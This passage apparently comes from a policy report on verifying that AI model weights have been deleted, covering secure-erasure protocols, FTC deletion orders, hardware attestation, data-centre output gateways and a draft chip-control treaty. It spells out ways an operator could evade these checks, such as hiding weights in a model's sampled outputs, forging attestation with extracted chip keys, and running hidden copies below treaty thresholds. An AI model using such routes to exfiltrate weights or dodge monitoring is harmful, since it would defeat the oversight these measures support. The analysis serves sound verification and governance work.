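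A guarantee that 90 per cent of the memory has been erased may be a reasonable compromise when the concern is malicious software on a small chip. On the 61.5-terabyte server, it would leave room for six copies of the model, and even a 99 per cent guarantee would leave room for one compressed copy. But a server can answer questions much faster than the test devices, which communicated by Bluetooth. Answering 850 questions would take less than a second at one millisecond each.

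The time limit is less useful in a data centre for another reason. Reading a block from a flash drive takes very roughly 100 microseconds, so the limit can't be much shorter than that. In 100 microseconds, light can travel 15 kilometres and back. The limit would rule out help from another city, but an accomplice in the next rack with the data already in fast memory could easily beat it. Unplugging the cables is a cruder way to prevent outside help, but it works better.

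Researchers have also tried to reduce the amount of data that the verifier sends. Instead of filling the memory directly, the verifier can send a short random seed, from which the device computes the data itself. It produces a long series of values, or labels, each by hashing together several earlier ones:

$$\text{label}(v) = h\big(v,\ \text{label}(v_1),\ \dots,\ \text{label}(v_d)\big)$$

The device fills its memory with a set of these labels. The designers choose the pattern of connections so that a device that had discarded some labels would need a long chain of calculations to rebuild one, and would miss the time limit.

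Gil-Pons and colleagues compared seven such protocols on three cheap microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away as the verifier. These are some of their results for erasing 8 kilobytes on the fastest chip:

| What the verifier sends | How it checks | Memory erased | Safe against a distant accomplice? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random data filling the memory (Perito and Tsudik) | Keyed digest | All | No | 23.2 s |
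| Random data filling the memory (Bursuc and colleagues) | 71 timed questions | 90% | Yes | 29.7 s |
| Short seed (a 2011 design) | Questions about labels | All | No | 1.9 s |
| Short seed (a 2014 design) | Questions about labels | 1/32 | No | 1.3 s |
| Short seed (Bursuc and colleagues) | 71 timed questions | 90% | Yes | 7.2 s |

The seed-based designs did well here because Bluetooth was slow and the memory was tiny, but neither is true of an AI server. The 2011 design needs computing time that grows with the square of the memory. Going from 8 kilobytes to 1.5 terabytes multiplies the memory by nearly 190 million and the computing time by about 35 million billion, and no faster chip will make up for that. The 2014 design guarantees the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, so a server could keep almost everything. For devices with a large memory and a fast connection, Gil-Pons and colleagues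 recommend the protocols that send all the random data. The simplest method therefore seems best for a server, even though it takes 82 minutes.

Nobody seems to have tested these protocols on anything close to a 60-terabyte server. The basic argument doesn't depend on scale, but a server has many more components that can store data than a microcontroller, and the adversary may be the government that owns the server rather than a virus.

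Passing the test also doesn't mean that the old data is beyond recovery. Bursuc and colleagues stress that a proof of secure erasure is "not a data erasure tool", because it shows only that the device filled its memory with new data, and a laboratory might still find traces of the old. An inspector at the server could switch it off and watch someone melt the drives, which would be quicker and more convincing. The protocols are more useful when the inspector cannot visit often or the owner wants to keep using the disks.

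### Why no test can rule out another copy

Suppose two companies with identical servers must delete the same model. One has no other copy, but the other copied the weights to a small drive a month ago, unplugged it and locked it in a safe. A verifier gives both servers the most demanding test possible.

Both companies pass. The server at the dishonest company can fill its memory, compute its digests and answer timed questions exactly as the honest company's server does, because the drive in the safe plays no part in any of this. Whatever the test is,

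$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hidden copy}) = P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no hidden copy}),$$

provided the dishonest company chooses to behave like the honest one. A test that honest companies nearly always pass is a test that dishonest companies can nearly always pass too.

Passing should therefore not change the verifier's opinion about hidden copies. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a copy exists after the test are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities, which is 1. In the earlier example, 500 people and systems had access to the weights, and there was a 39 per cent chance that at least one had kept a copy. If all the official servers then passed a perfect erasure test, the chance of a copy elsewhere would still be 39 per cent.

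Better cryptography can't get around this, because anyone who has a file can answer every question as if they didn't have it. Proving that you do have a file is easy. A cloud storage company can do it by answering questions about randomly chosen blocks, and Perito and Tsudik borrowed their spot check from a method for doing this.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (Trujillo-Rasua, 2019) proves a related result about a single device. In its model, no protocol can guarantee that the device has erased its memory unless dishonest helpers have to stay some minimum distance away. A verifier can counter a helper who takes part in the test by jamming signals, setting time limits or cutting cables. These measures don't work against a hidden copy on a drive in a safe, because the drive sends no signals during the test.

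The argument covers only what a verifier can learn by exchanging messages with the company after someone could already have made a copy. The verifier might still find the safe or question the engineer who filled it. Records made at the time of the copying, or signed statements from chips that had controlled the weights since training, could also reveal the copying. All of these methods depend on the copying having left a trace, and a verifier who arrives only for the deletion may be too late to collect it.

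### The quantum exception

The argument also assumes that people can copy information without disturbing it. This is true of any ordinary file, but not of information held in quantum states. A single photon can carry a bit in its polarisation, which may be straight (horizontal or vertical) or diagonal (leaning left or right). Someone who measures a diagonal photon with a straight filter gets a random answer and destroys the original bit. The laws of physics also rule out perfectly copying a photon in an unknown state.

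In 2020 the cryptographers Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used these facts to design a form of encryption with certified deletion, in which the recipient of an encrypted message can prove that it has given up the chance to read it. Leaving out the correction of errors, it works roughly as follows:

1. The sender encodes random bits in a series of photons, making each one straight or diagonal at random and keeping those choices secret. The bits in the straight photons serve as the key that hides the message.
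2. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon with a diagonal filter and sends back the results. This destroys the bits in the straight photons.
3. The sender checks the results for the diagonal photons, whose correct values it already knows.

A recipient who wanted to cheat could measure the photons with a straight filter and save the key. But it doesn't know which photons are which, so it would also spoil the diagonal ones and would have to guess their values. With 100 diagonal photons, it would guess them all correctly with probability

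$$2^{-100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}.$$

After an honest deletion, the recipient cannot read the message even if it later learns all the sender's secret choices. Other cryptographers have since extended the idea to more kinds of encryption, including public-key encryption.

This gets around the argument about the safe because the recipient could not have made a spare copy of the photons. But it does not help with a model that already exists as an ordinary file. A developer could encode the weights in photons, prove that it had destroyed the photons, and still have the original file on a drive. Certified deletion also works only if the recipient has never read the message. Today's AI chips need the weights as ordinary numbers, so anyone who has run the model has had a chance to copy it.

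The method might eventually suit an outside custodian that stores an encrypted backup and never runs the model. The parties would need to put only the short key into quantum form, not the whole terabyte of weights, but the custodian would have to keep the fragile quantum states undisturbed for as long as it held the backup. After deleting those states, it could prove that it could no longer read its copy. The developer's original would be unaffected.

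## Certificates and hardware attestation as evidence of deletion

No test of a server can rule out a copy elsewhere, so a verifier may have to rely on an attestation, a signed statement that the weights are gone. People usually call it a certificate when a person or company signs it, and hardware attestation when a chip does. American regulators have for several years accepted certificates stating that AI models were deleted.

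### What American deletion orders required

In May 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, which had run a photo storage app called Ever, to delete face-recognition models. The FTC accused the company of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the accusations.

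The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" from the biometric data of users of Everalbum's Ever app. The words "in part" presumably include compressed and further-trained versions. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the models and send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming the deletion. It could keep a model if a court or another law required it to, for instance as evidence in a lawsuit, but it had to explain what it was keeping and why, and swear a further statement once it had deleted the model.

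The order did not require anyone from outside to count the models before deletion or examine the machines afterwards. If the FTC became suspicious, it could demand records and more sworn reports within ten days, interview employees who agreed to talk, and send staff posing as customers. But the order did not require an inventory of the models, so investigators might have had little to check the company's answers against.

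The company, by then renamed Paravision, sent the FTC a compliance report in May 2022, which its chief executive signed under penalty of perjury. The report covers the deletion in one sentence, which confirms that the company had submitted its statements on time. It also includes forms signed by about 30 employees, confirming that they had received a copy of the order. The forms did not include a statement that the employee had no copy of a model.

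Paravision was still selling face recognition, and it told the FTC that it had not trained its current products on data from Ever, which may well be true. An expert could have tested whether the new models were derived from the old ones by comparing their weights, but the company had to delete the old weights. A regulator could avoid this problem by having a neutral party keep a sample of the old weights that is too small to run but large enough for a comparison.

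In 2022 a similar order covered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had marketed a weight-management service to children as young as eight. The Justice Department announced a $1.5 million penalty, and the companies had to destroy any algorithms derived from the children's data. As in the earlier case, they had to swear to the deletion under penalty of perjury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The government and the companies submitted the terms to a federal court in a *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022). A company that violates a court order risks punishment for contempt.

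The Rite Aid order of December 2023 went further because it dealt with copies held by others. The FTC required the pharmacy chain, which had used face recognition on its customers, to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. HIPAA Journal reports that Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos and 60 days to identify and instruct the third parties that had received them. Instructing third parties is weaker than inspecting them, but it obliges the company to find out who has a copy. The order also required independent assessments, which the privacy group EPIC welcomed, but these concern Rite Aid's information security and would not necessarily establish that the algorithms were gone.

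### Deletions and demands since 2025

Clarifai, an AI company that makes facial-recognition software, received nearly three million user photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. On 7 April 2026, after the FTC settled with OkCupid, Clarifai certified to the agency that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models there had been or how long they had been in use.

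This is weaker evidence than Everalbum's sworn statement, at least for the models. Clarifai had up to 12 years to copy, license or build on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* points out that it is unknown whether any survive elsewhere. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the settlement created no continuing compliance programme that might have found a surviving copy.

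The FTC may be losing interest in deletion orders. In July 2025 the White House told it to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing company, according to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026). The Rytr order had not required the company to delete a model. But in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard the deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, suggest that the agency could abandon deletion orders.

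Copyright cases might produce the next deletion orders. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, asked the court to order the destruction of models and training sets that contain its articles. In its 2025 settlement with a group of authors, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but it did not have to destroy any models. Deleting a training file does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

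### Cambridge Analytica's deletion certificate

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data on what Facebook later estimated was up to 87 million of its users. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of this from a newspaper article in December 2015 and demanded that everyone involved delete the data and certify that they had. Kogan, the company and Christopher Wylie, one of its former employees, all certified that they had deleted it. Wylie later said that he only had to tick a box on a form, sign it and send it back.

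In March 2018 The New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica still had most or all of the data, and that its reporters had seen some of it. The company insisted it had deleted everything. Facebook then sent forensic investigators to Cambridge Analytica's offices, more than two years after first asking for the deletion. Britain's data protection regulator told them to leave so that they would not interfere with its own investigation. In 2019, after the company had gone bankrupt, the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

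Facebook had accepted the certificates without checking whether the data had been deleted. It was poorly suited to verify the deletion because a thorough search might have embarrassed it by drawing attention to how much data it had let out. Wylie and the journalists he spoke to exposed the problem without help from the certification process.

The data could also have survived without anyone lying. Several people had handled it, so a signatory could truthfully certify that his own copy was gone while another remained on a colleague's laptop. The same problem arises when a developer has shared a model with cloud partners, evaluators and customers.

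### What gives a certificate force

A certificate is more credible if lying would be costly for whoever signs it. If a company would gain *G* by secretly keeping a model, and would pay a penalty *F* if caught, which happens with probability *p*, then lying pays on average whenever

$$G > pF.$$

Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to its developer and the chance of getting caught is 5 per cent. The penalty would have to exceed

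$$\frac{\$1\ \text{billion}}{0.05} = \$20\ \text{billion}$$

to make lying unprofitable. Few regulators could impose that. It is much easier to deter an individual, because an executive who swears to a false statement risks prison but would receive only a small part of the gain. This is a good reason to require a named person's signature.

In the United States, people commit perjury only if they swear to something they do not believe. A chief executive who swears that all copies were deleted, honestly relying on engineers who forgot a backup, has committed no crime, and might even prefer not to ask too many questions. A better order would require the person in charge of each place where copies arise, such as training storage, backups and research servers, to sign a description of the search and its result. The company would then need several people to lie, and people who had to describe a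 search would probably be more likely to do one.

The certificate should also identify what the company deleted. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a tool that would help, called a cryptographic commitment. A company publishes a short string computed from a file, which reveals nothing about the contents but prevents the company from later substituting a different file. If a developer published a commitment to each model when training finished, it could not delete an unimportant model years later and claim that this was the one it had been ordered to delete.

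Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detecting a hidden copy. If each person who knows about it has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent if 20 people know, but only 14 per cent if 3 do. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but uncertain to work because they depend heavily on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Whistleblowers are likely to be less useful against a hidden copy than against secret training of a large model, because one person can copy a model but training a large one in secret would take many.

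All of this assumes that someone can punish whoever signs a false certificate. If a government has decided to keep a model, it will not prosecute the official who signs one on its behalf. Other governments could impose sanctions, but they would first need evidence that the certificate was false.

### Auditors under the White House accord

An outside auditor could check a certificate before anyone relied on it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to use outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reports that it was described as "morally binding".

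The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). None of the five dated commitments mentions the storage, copying or deletion of weights. An auditor might still examine these if a company counted protection of its weights among its safety controls and agreed to include them in the audit's scope.

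Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord because it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her example is a firm that reviews controls it helped to design and issues a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring her business, but her criticism seems right. The scope of an assessment could also be quite narrow, so for deletion the auditor would need the right to inspect machines and records that the company had left off its list.

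Auditors could be most useful if they started work long before a deletion order, since one who arrived after the deletion would mostly be checking paperwork. An auditor who had checked a developer's log of copies every few months from the start of training could give a regulator evidence from before the order, rather than records the developer compiled in response to it.

### How a chip signs a statement

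In hardware attestation, a chip reports which software it is running and signs the report with a secret key that its maker built in. The signature is useful because, as Balan and colleagues explain, someone without the key can't produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. Anyone can check a signature with the matching public key.

Suppose a verifier wants evidence that a server has run a particular erasure program. The procedure would go roughly like this:

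1. The verifier and the owner agree on the program. Both can read its code.
2. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.
3. The chip computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads, beginning with the code that starts the machine.
4. The chip runs the erasure program, then signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and the result.
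5. The verifier checks the signature, the random number and the chip maker's certificate for the key. It also compares the hashes with those of the agreed software.

The chip usually combines the hashes into one running value. When it loads the *i*th piece of software, it computes

$$m_i = h\big(m_{i-1},\ h(\text{software}_i)\big),$$

where *h* is the hash function and *m* is the running value. Changing any piece of software, or the order in which they load, changes the final value. The owner therefore can't slip in a program that copies the weights before the erasure program starts, provided the record covers everything that could reach them.

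The erasure program should run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip designed to stop even the machine's operating system from reading or altering the program and its data. Examples include Nvidia's confidential computing mode and Apple's Secure Enclave.

### What a signed report could and couldn't show

If the chip is secure, a valid report shows that a genuine chip ran the agreed program after the verifier sent its random number, and that the program finished. If the program was written to overwrite the chip's own memory or destroy an encryption key inside it, the report is good evidence that this happened. The program could also carry out a proof of secure erasure.

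The report is weaker evidence about other parts of the same server. If a flash drive falsely indicated that it had erased itself, the chip would accurately record and sign that false status. It is safer to store the weights on the drive only in encrypted form, with the key inside the chip.

A server's signed report also contains no information about other machines. Signed photographs have the same limitation. Some digital cameras now sign their photographs with a key held in a tamper-proof chip, which Balan and colleagues describe as a way to increase confidence that a particular device took a picture. A signed photograph of an empty room might be excellent evidence that the room was empty, but it would not show that the room next door was empty too.

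Developers could get more from attestation if they used it throughout a model's life. Suppose a developer kept the weights encrypted from the first day of training, and a key server released the key only to chips that had proved they were running approved software. That software would never export readable weights. Each release would go into a log, and each chip would later sign a report when it destroyed its key. The records would then have to satisfy

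$$\text{keys released} = \text{keys destroyed} + \text{keys still in chips}.$$

This resembles the weekly reconciliation of rockets at Blue Grass. If the server had released 1,000 keys and 998 machines had sent valid reports of destruction, the verifier would know which two machines to look for. The developer would also have to destroy the key server's own copy, and the verifier would need evidence that nobody had used an unlogged copy.

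Such a system would address the problem of finding every copy, at least for copies made inside it. But the developer would have to set it up before saving the first checkpoint, and researchers would need approval for every program that touched the weights.

Other cryptographic tools do not remove this need. Balan and colleagues discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove, without revealing the weights, that it performed a calculation correctly. One type is designed to prove that a company has removed the influence of particular training data from a model, but as with any unlearning, the company could still have the old version.

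### Whether today's chips would withstand their owner

Companies mostly use trusted execution environments to protect a customer's data on rented machines. When deletion is being verified, the suspect is the machine's owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory. A state could ruin hundreds of chips while learning how to open one.

Most experts who have examined the problem doubt that current chips are secure enough to rely on. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 overview from a research institute that favours halting advanced AI development, warns that current security measures are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key. This warning concerns chips that report their location, but someone with the key could sign a false report of erasure just as easily. The longer study it is based on, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,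 also warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against states. Baker and colleagues expect attackers to be able to bypass chips' built-in security features until research has progressed substantially, although they think these features could eventually be the most precise way to verify claims. Researchers have also published physical attacks on the protected modes of widely used processors.

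A compromised chip would be hard to notice, because a false report signed with a stolen key looks exactly like a genuine one. Opening a sealed door, by contrast, usually breaks the seal.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain in *Part III* of a study of more secure AI chips why commercial designs are likely to fall short. Manufacturers expect attackers less determined than a state, they rush to release new products, and their customers struggle to judge security. Aarne and Petrie also note that a state would need to compromise many chips to break rules on training, but compromising one might be enough to extract a powerful model. This difference is especially important for deletion.

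This undermines some otherwise sensible precautions, such as Aarne and Petrie's suggestion to test a random sample of finished devices thoroughly, perhaps one in 1,000. If a state had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the test would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, but the chance would fall to 0.1 per cent if there were only one to find. Sampling chemical shells worked because a state that faked only a few of them gained little. Here a single compromised chip could be enough, and the state might not have to interfere with production if it could open a chip after buying it.

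The verifier also has to trust the chip's maker, which could keep a copy of the built-in keys or leave a hidden weakness. China and the United States would each have good reason to doubt a signature from a chip made in the other country. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each side could then trust its own processor, but both would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, and Aarne and Petrie regard physical protection as a less established science than cryptography.

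For now, hardware attestation seems more suitable for a regulator dealing with a domestic company than for rival states. A company can attack its own chips too, but it would need specialists who might talk, and it would risk prosecution.

### Certifying only after inspectors have watched

The OPCW confirms that a chemical weapon has been destroyed only after its own inspectors have observed the destruction; a state's certification is not enough. The only evidence of deletion that the FTC's order to Everalbum required was a sworn statement from the company under investigation.

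The OPCW uses some evidence from a state's own equipment, such as authenticated instrument readings from a destruction plant. Hardware attestation could provide similar evidence that a model has been deleted. Inspectors on site would check that the server is the one on the inventory, that nobody has opened it, and that the signed report comes from it.

Hardware attestation would save a lot of time at a large data centre. Testing 10,000 servers one after another, at 82 minutes each, would take about 19 months. Inspectors could instead collect signed attestation reports from all of them in a day and then open and test a random selection. They would need to choose those servers themselves, without warning, so that the owner couldn't prepare particular machines for the visit.

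## Guarding the hardware instead of deleting the weights

If nobody can show that every copy of a model is gone, governments could instead guard the machines that hold the weights so that no further copy leaves. They could also control the machines able to run the model, which would make a hidden copy much less useful. In both forms of hardware custody, inspectors supervise large, expensive equipment instead of hunting for a file.

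### Seals, cameras and searches

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience guarding equipment that stays in use. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote in the notes to their draft AI treaty. They also note that American regulators station two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

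A data centre could use much the same safeguards. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that reveal tampering, sealed enclosures around servers, and checks of a building's design during construction to rule out hidden rooms. Inspectors would open a random sample of the enclosures. These measures should reveal the removal of a server, much as seals at a chemical weapons depot would reveal a missing shell.

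Guards would also have to search everyone who leaves, to catch anyone carrying out a memory card the size of a fingernail. Baker and colleagues propose such exit checks for the small, secure data centres where inspectors would analyse evidence, along with metal screening to block radio signals. They accept that someone might bribe a guard, but note that AI companies already run this risk in their own data centres.

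None of this detects copying over a network, which leaves every seal intact. To detect that, inspectors need network taps, which record the data passing along a cable. Tapping the links between individual chips would be very difficult because they carry terabytes per second and the chip makers would have to redesign them. Links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes per second, so one tap there would still fill a 1-terabyte drive every ten seconds. The cables that leave the building carry much less data, and weights sent out over the network have to pass through them.

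### Recording everything that leaves a data centre

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway for those outer cables. Its purpose is to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, and a copy of the weights would be one example. It would work like this:

1. The operator routes every data cable between its AI machines and the outside world through the gateway.
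2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet where the operator could hide a message. Packets carry labels, such as port numbers, that the sender can choose fairly freely. The gateway replaces them with random values that the operator and the verifier generate together, so neither side controls the result.
3. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the operator could otherwise send a message through their timing.
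4. A processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter, which simply diverts some of the light, gives the operator the same signal. The operator can therefore check that the verifier receives nothing else.
5. The operator stores the full data, and the verifier stores the hashes.
6. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them. The operator sends that data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hashes and reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same output. The verifier learns the result without seeing the data.

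The main advantage is that neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Hardware attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip's maker, but in this scheme each side uses splitters to monitor the other's components. A splitter is also much simpler to inspect than a modern chip.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the engineers' time. The operator would also have to store a year of records. They assume 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, with 200 bytes of data sent for each token:

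$$10^5 \times 2{,}000 \times 200 \text{ bytes} \times 3.15 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 1.26 \times 10^{18} \text{ bytes}.$$

That would fill about 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes, costing around €22.5 million in total, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre that size. The estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes no compression and a very wasteful data format, but it doesn't include the cost of guards, cameras or the facility that reruns the work.

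The gateway was still only a design in June 2026. A software simulation of it handled 39 megabits per second, while the data centre in this example would send out about 320,000 megabits per second. But other engineers have built equipment that does parts of the job at 100,000 megabits per second, so speed is probably not the biggest obstacle.

Random checks are less effective against a copied model than against a large secret project. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records. In their example, a 1-terabyte model would be less than a millionth of the year's outgoing data, so the verifier would need about 3.8 million checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Computers could do most of the checking, but requiring the operator to explain every large transfer would be easier,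 unless the operator had sent the copy in small pieces across many ordinary replies.

### What could still leak out

An operator could also hide the weights inside the model's answers. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and an operator could steer those choices so that the words carried a secret message. Rerunning the model would expose crude attempts. But the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different runs, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations, which leave room for roughly 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each, the leak would be

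$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 4 \times 10^7 \text{ bits per second},$$

and a 1-terabyte model would be out in

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{4 \times 10^7 \text{ bits per second}} = 2 \times 10^5 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.3 \text{ days}.$$

This is the worst case, in which every chip runs at full speed and the operator controls every answer. The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable, so the verifier no longer has to tolerate any deviation. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this, supposedly with little loss of speed. The other leaks are much smaller. An operator who faked hardware failures could send about 1,000 bits a day, and at that rate a terabyte would take some 22 million years.

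A model that isn't running produces no answers to hide anything in. Scher and colleagues' treaty would require chips to be switched off whenever inspectors couldn't verify their use, and inspectors would keep confirming that they stayed off. Sealing and unplugging the machines would then make the gateway mostly unnecessary. But erasing the machines would be simpler, and would at least get rid of their copies of the weights for good. Guarding them makes more sense if the owner still has permission to use the model.

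The gateway also provides no evidence about the time before its installation, so, like a log of copies, it is far more useful if the developer starts using it when training begins. The evidence would cover only one site, so a cloud partner or customer with the weights would need its own gateway and guards.

### Controlling the machines that could run a copy

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is the most detailed plan for controlling AI chips. They wrote it to prevent anyone from training a superintelligent AI, not to deal with hidden copies of model weights, and that purpose affects nearly every number in it.

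The treaty would cover any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find all such groups, list them and bring them into declared sites open to inspection. The list would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the state would update it at least every 90 days.

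Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Anyone who wanted to transfer chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, which would stop an owner from reporting working chips as broken and keeping them.

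The treaty would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is made more practical by the small number of companies that make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, two or three companies make most of the memory, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China is building its own supply chain, which inspectors would also have to monitor. Any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

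At the declared sites, inspectors would check what the chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a large model requires much faster connections than running one, at least with the methods of 2025, so the owner could still run large models but not train new ones.

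### Existing models could keep running

The treaty would let people keep using existing AI models such as ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computing than the treaty would allow for new ones. The weights of many of these models were already public, and according to the treaty's notes, it isn't feasible to stop people from using them. The treaty would instead limit how much more anyone could train them.

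This is a sensible compromise for a treaty about new models, but as it stands the treaty would do little about a hidden copy of a banned one. Inspectors would mainly check that chips weren't training anything large. An owner could declare that a cluster was running a permitted model and run the banned one instead, and the power readings might be much the same. To catch this, inspectors would have to rerun samples of the work and confirm that the declared model had produced the answers. The treaty allows these checks, but they would have to become routine.

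Scher and colleagues write that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control the running of models as well as training, which would require more invasive measures. In August 2025 they didn't think this was clearly necessary, because it wasn't obvious that the models of the time could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a deletion order would presumably apply to a model that somebody already considered too dangerous to run.

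### How many chips a hidden copy needs

A model runs well only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter needs at least

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ GB}}{80 \text{ GB}} = 12.5,$$

or 13 chips. At 4 bits it needs 7. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice the owner would use two servers or one, which would leave some memory for the text the model is working on. The treaty covers groups *above* 16 H100s. Two servers contain exactly 16, so both versions of the model would fit on hardware that nobody has to declare.

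The threshold looks even looser with newer chips, because it limits computing speed, not memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 by this measure but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the 8-bit model, and would use only half the allowance.

A patient owner might not need AI chips at all. Many very large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model used 32 billion of them, at 8 bits each, the computer would have to read 32 gigabytes from memory per token. An ordinary server that reads its main memory at 500 gigabytes per second could then manage at most

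$$\frac{500}{32} \approx 16 \text{ tokens per second},$$

which is faster than most people read. A model that used all its parameters for every token would be painfully slow on the same machine, at one token every two seconds.

Serving many users at once takes far more hardware. Cankaya and colleagues cite a figure of about 14,800 tokens per second for a server with eight H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China, running DeepSeek's models. At that rate, two servers would produce 29,600 tokens per second. An AI agent working at 50 tokens per second is already faster than any human typist, and the two servers could run

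$$\frac{29{,}600}{50} \approx 590$$

of them simultaneously. DeepSeek got this speed from a somewhat smaller model and with many servers working together, so two isolated servers would do worse. But even a tenth of the speed would be enough for 59 agents working day and night.

| Use of a trillion-parameter model | Rough hardware needed | Compared with the 16-chip threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One patient user | An ordinary server with 1.5 terabytes of main memory | No AI chips to count |
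| A few users, weights at 4 bits | 8 H100s | Half |
| Dozens or perhaps hundreds of agents, weights at 8 bits | 16 H100s | At the limit, so not covered |
| 10 million people, each using 10,000 tokens a day | 630 H100s, and more for busy hours | About 39 times |

The threshold would therefore stop someone from secretly running a popular chatbot or replacing a large research workforce with AI. A small group could still use the model to break into computer networks, run a fraud or get help with a biological weapon, and it could pass the file on to others. Baker and colleagues, whose proposals cover only large-scale use, acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous on a much smaller scale.

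Scher and colleagues chose the threshold of 16 chips with training in mind. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit for new models, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and few hobbyists own that many. They say the threshold might have to fall to 8, but a single server of eight H100s can run the 4-bit model. A threshold low enough to catch it would have to cover parts of a server, which inspectors would struggle to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

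### How soon any of this could work

The two broadest studies of AI verification, both from July 2025, seem at first to disagree about how soon states could rely on these methods. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years to spread, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock.

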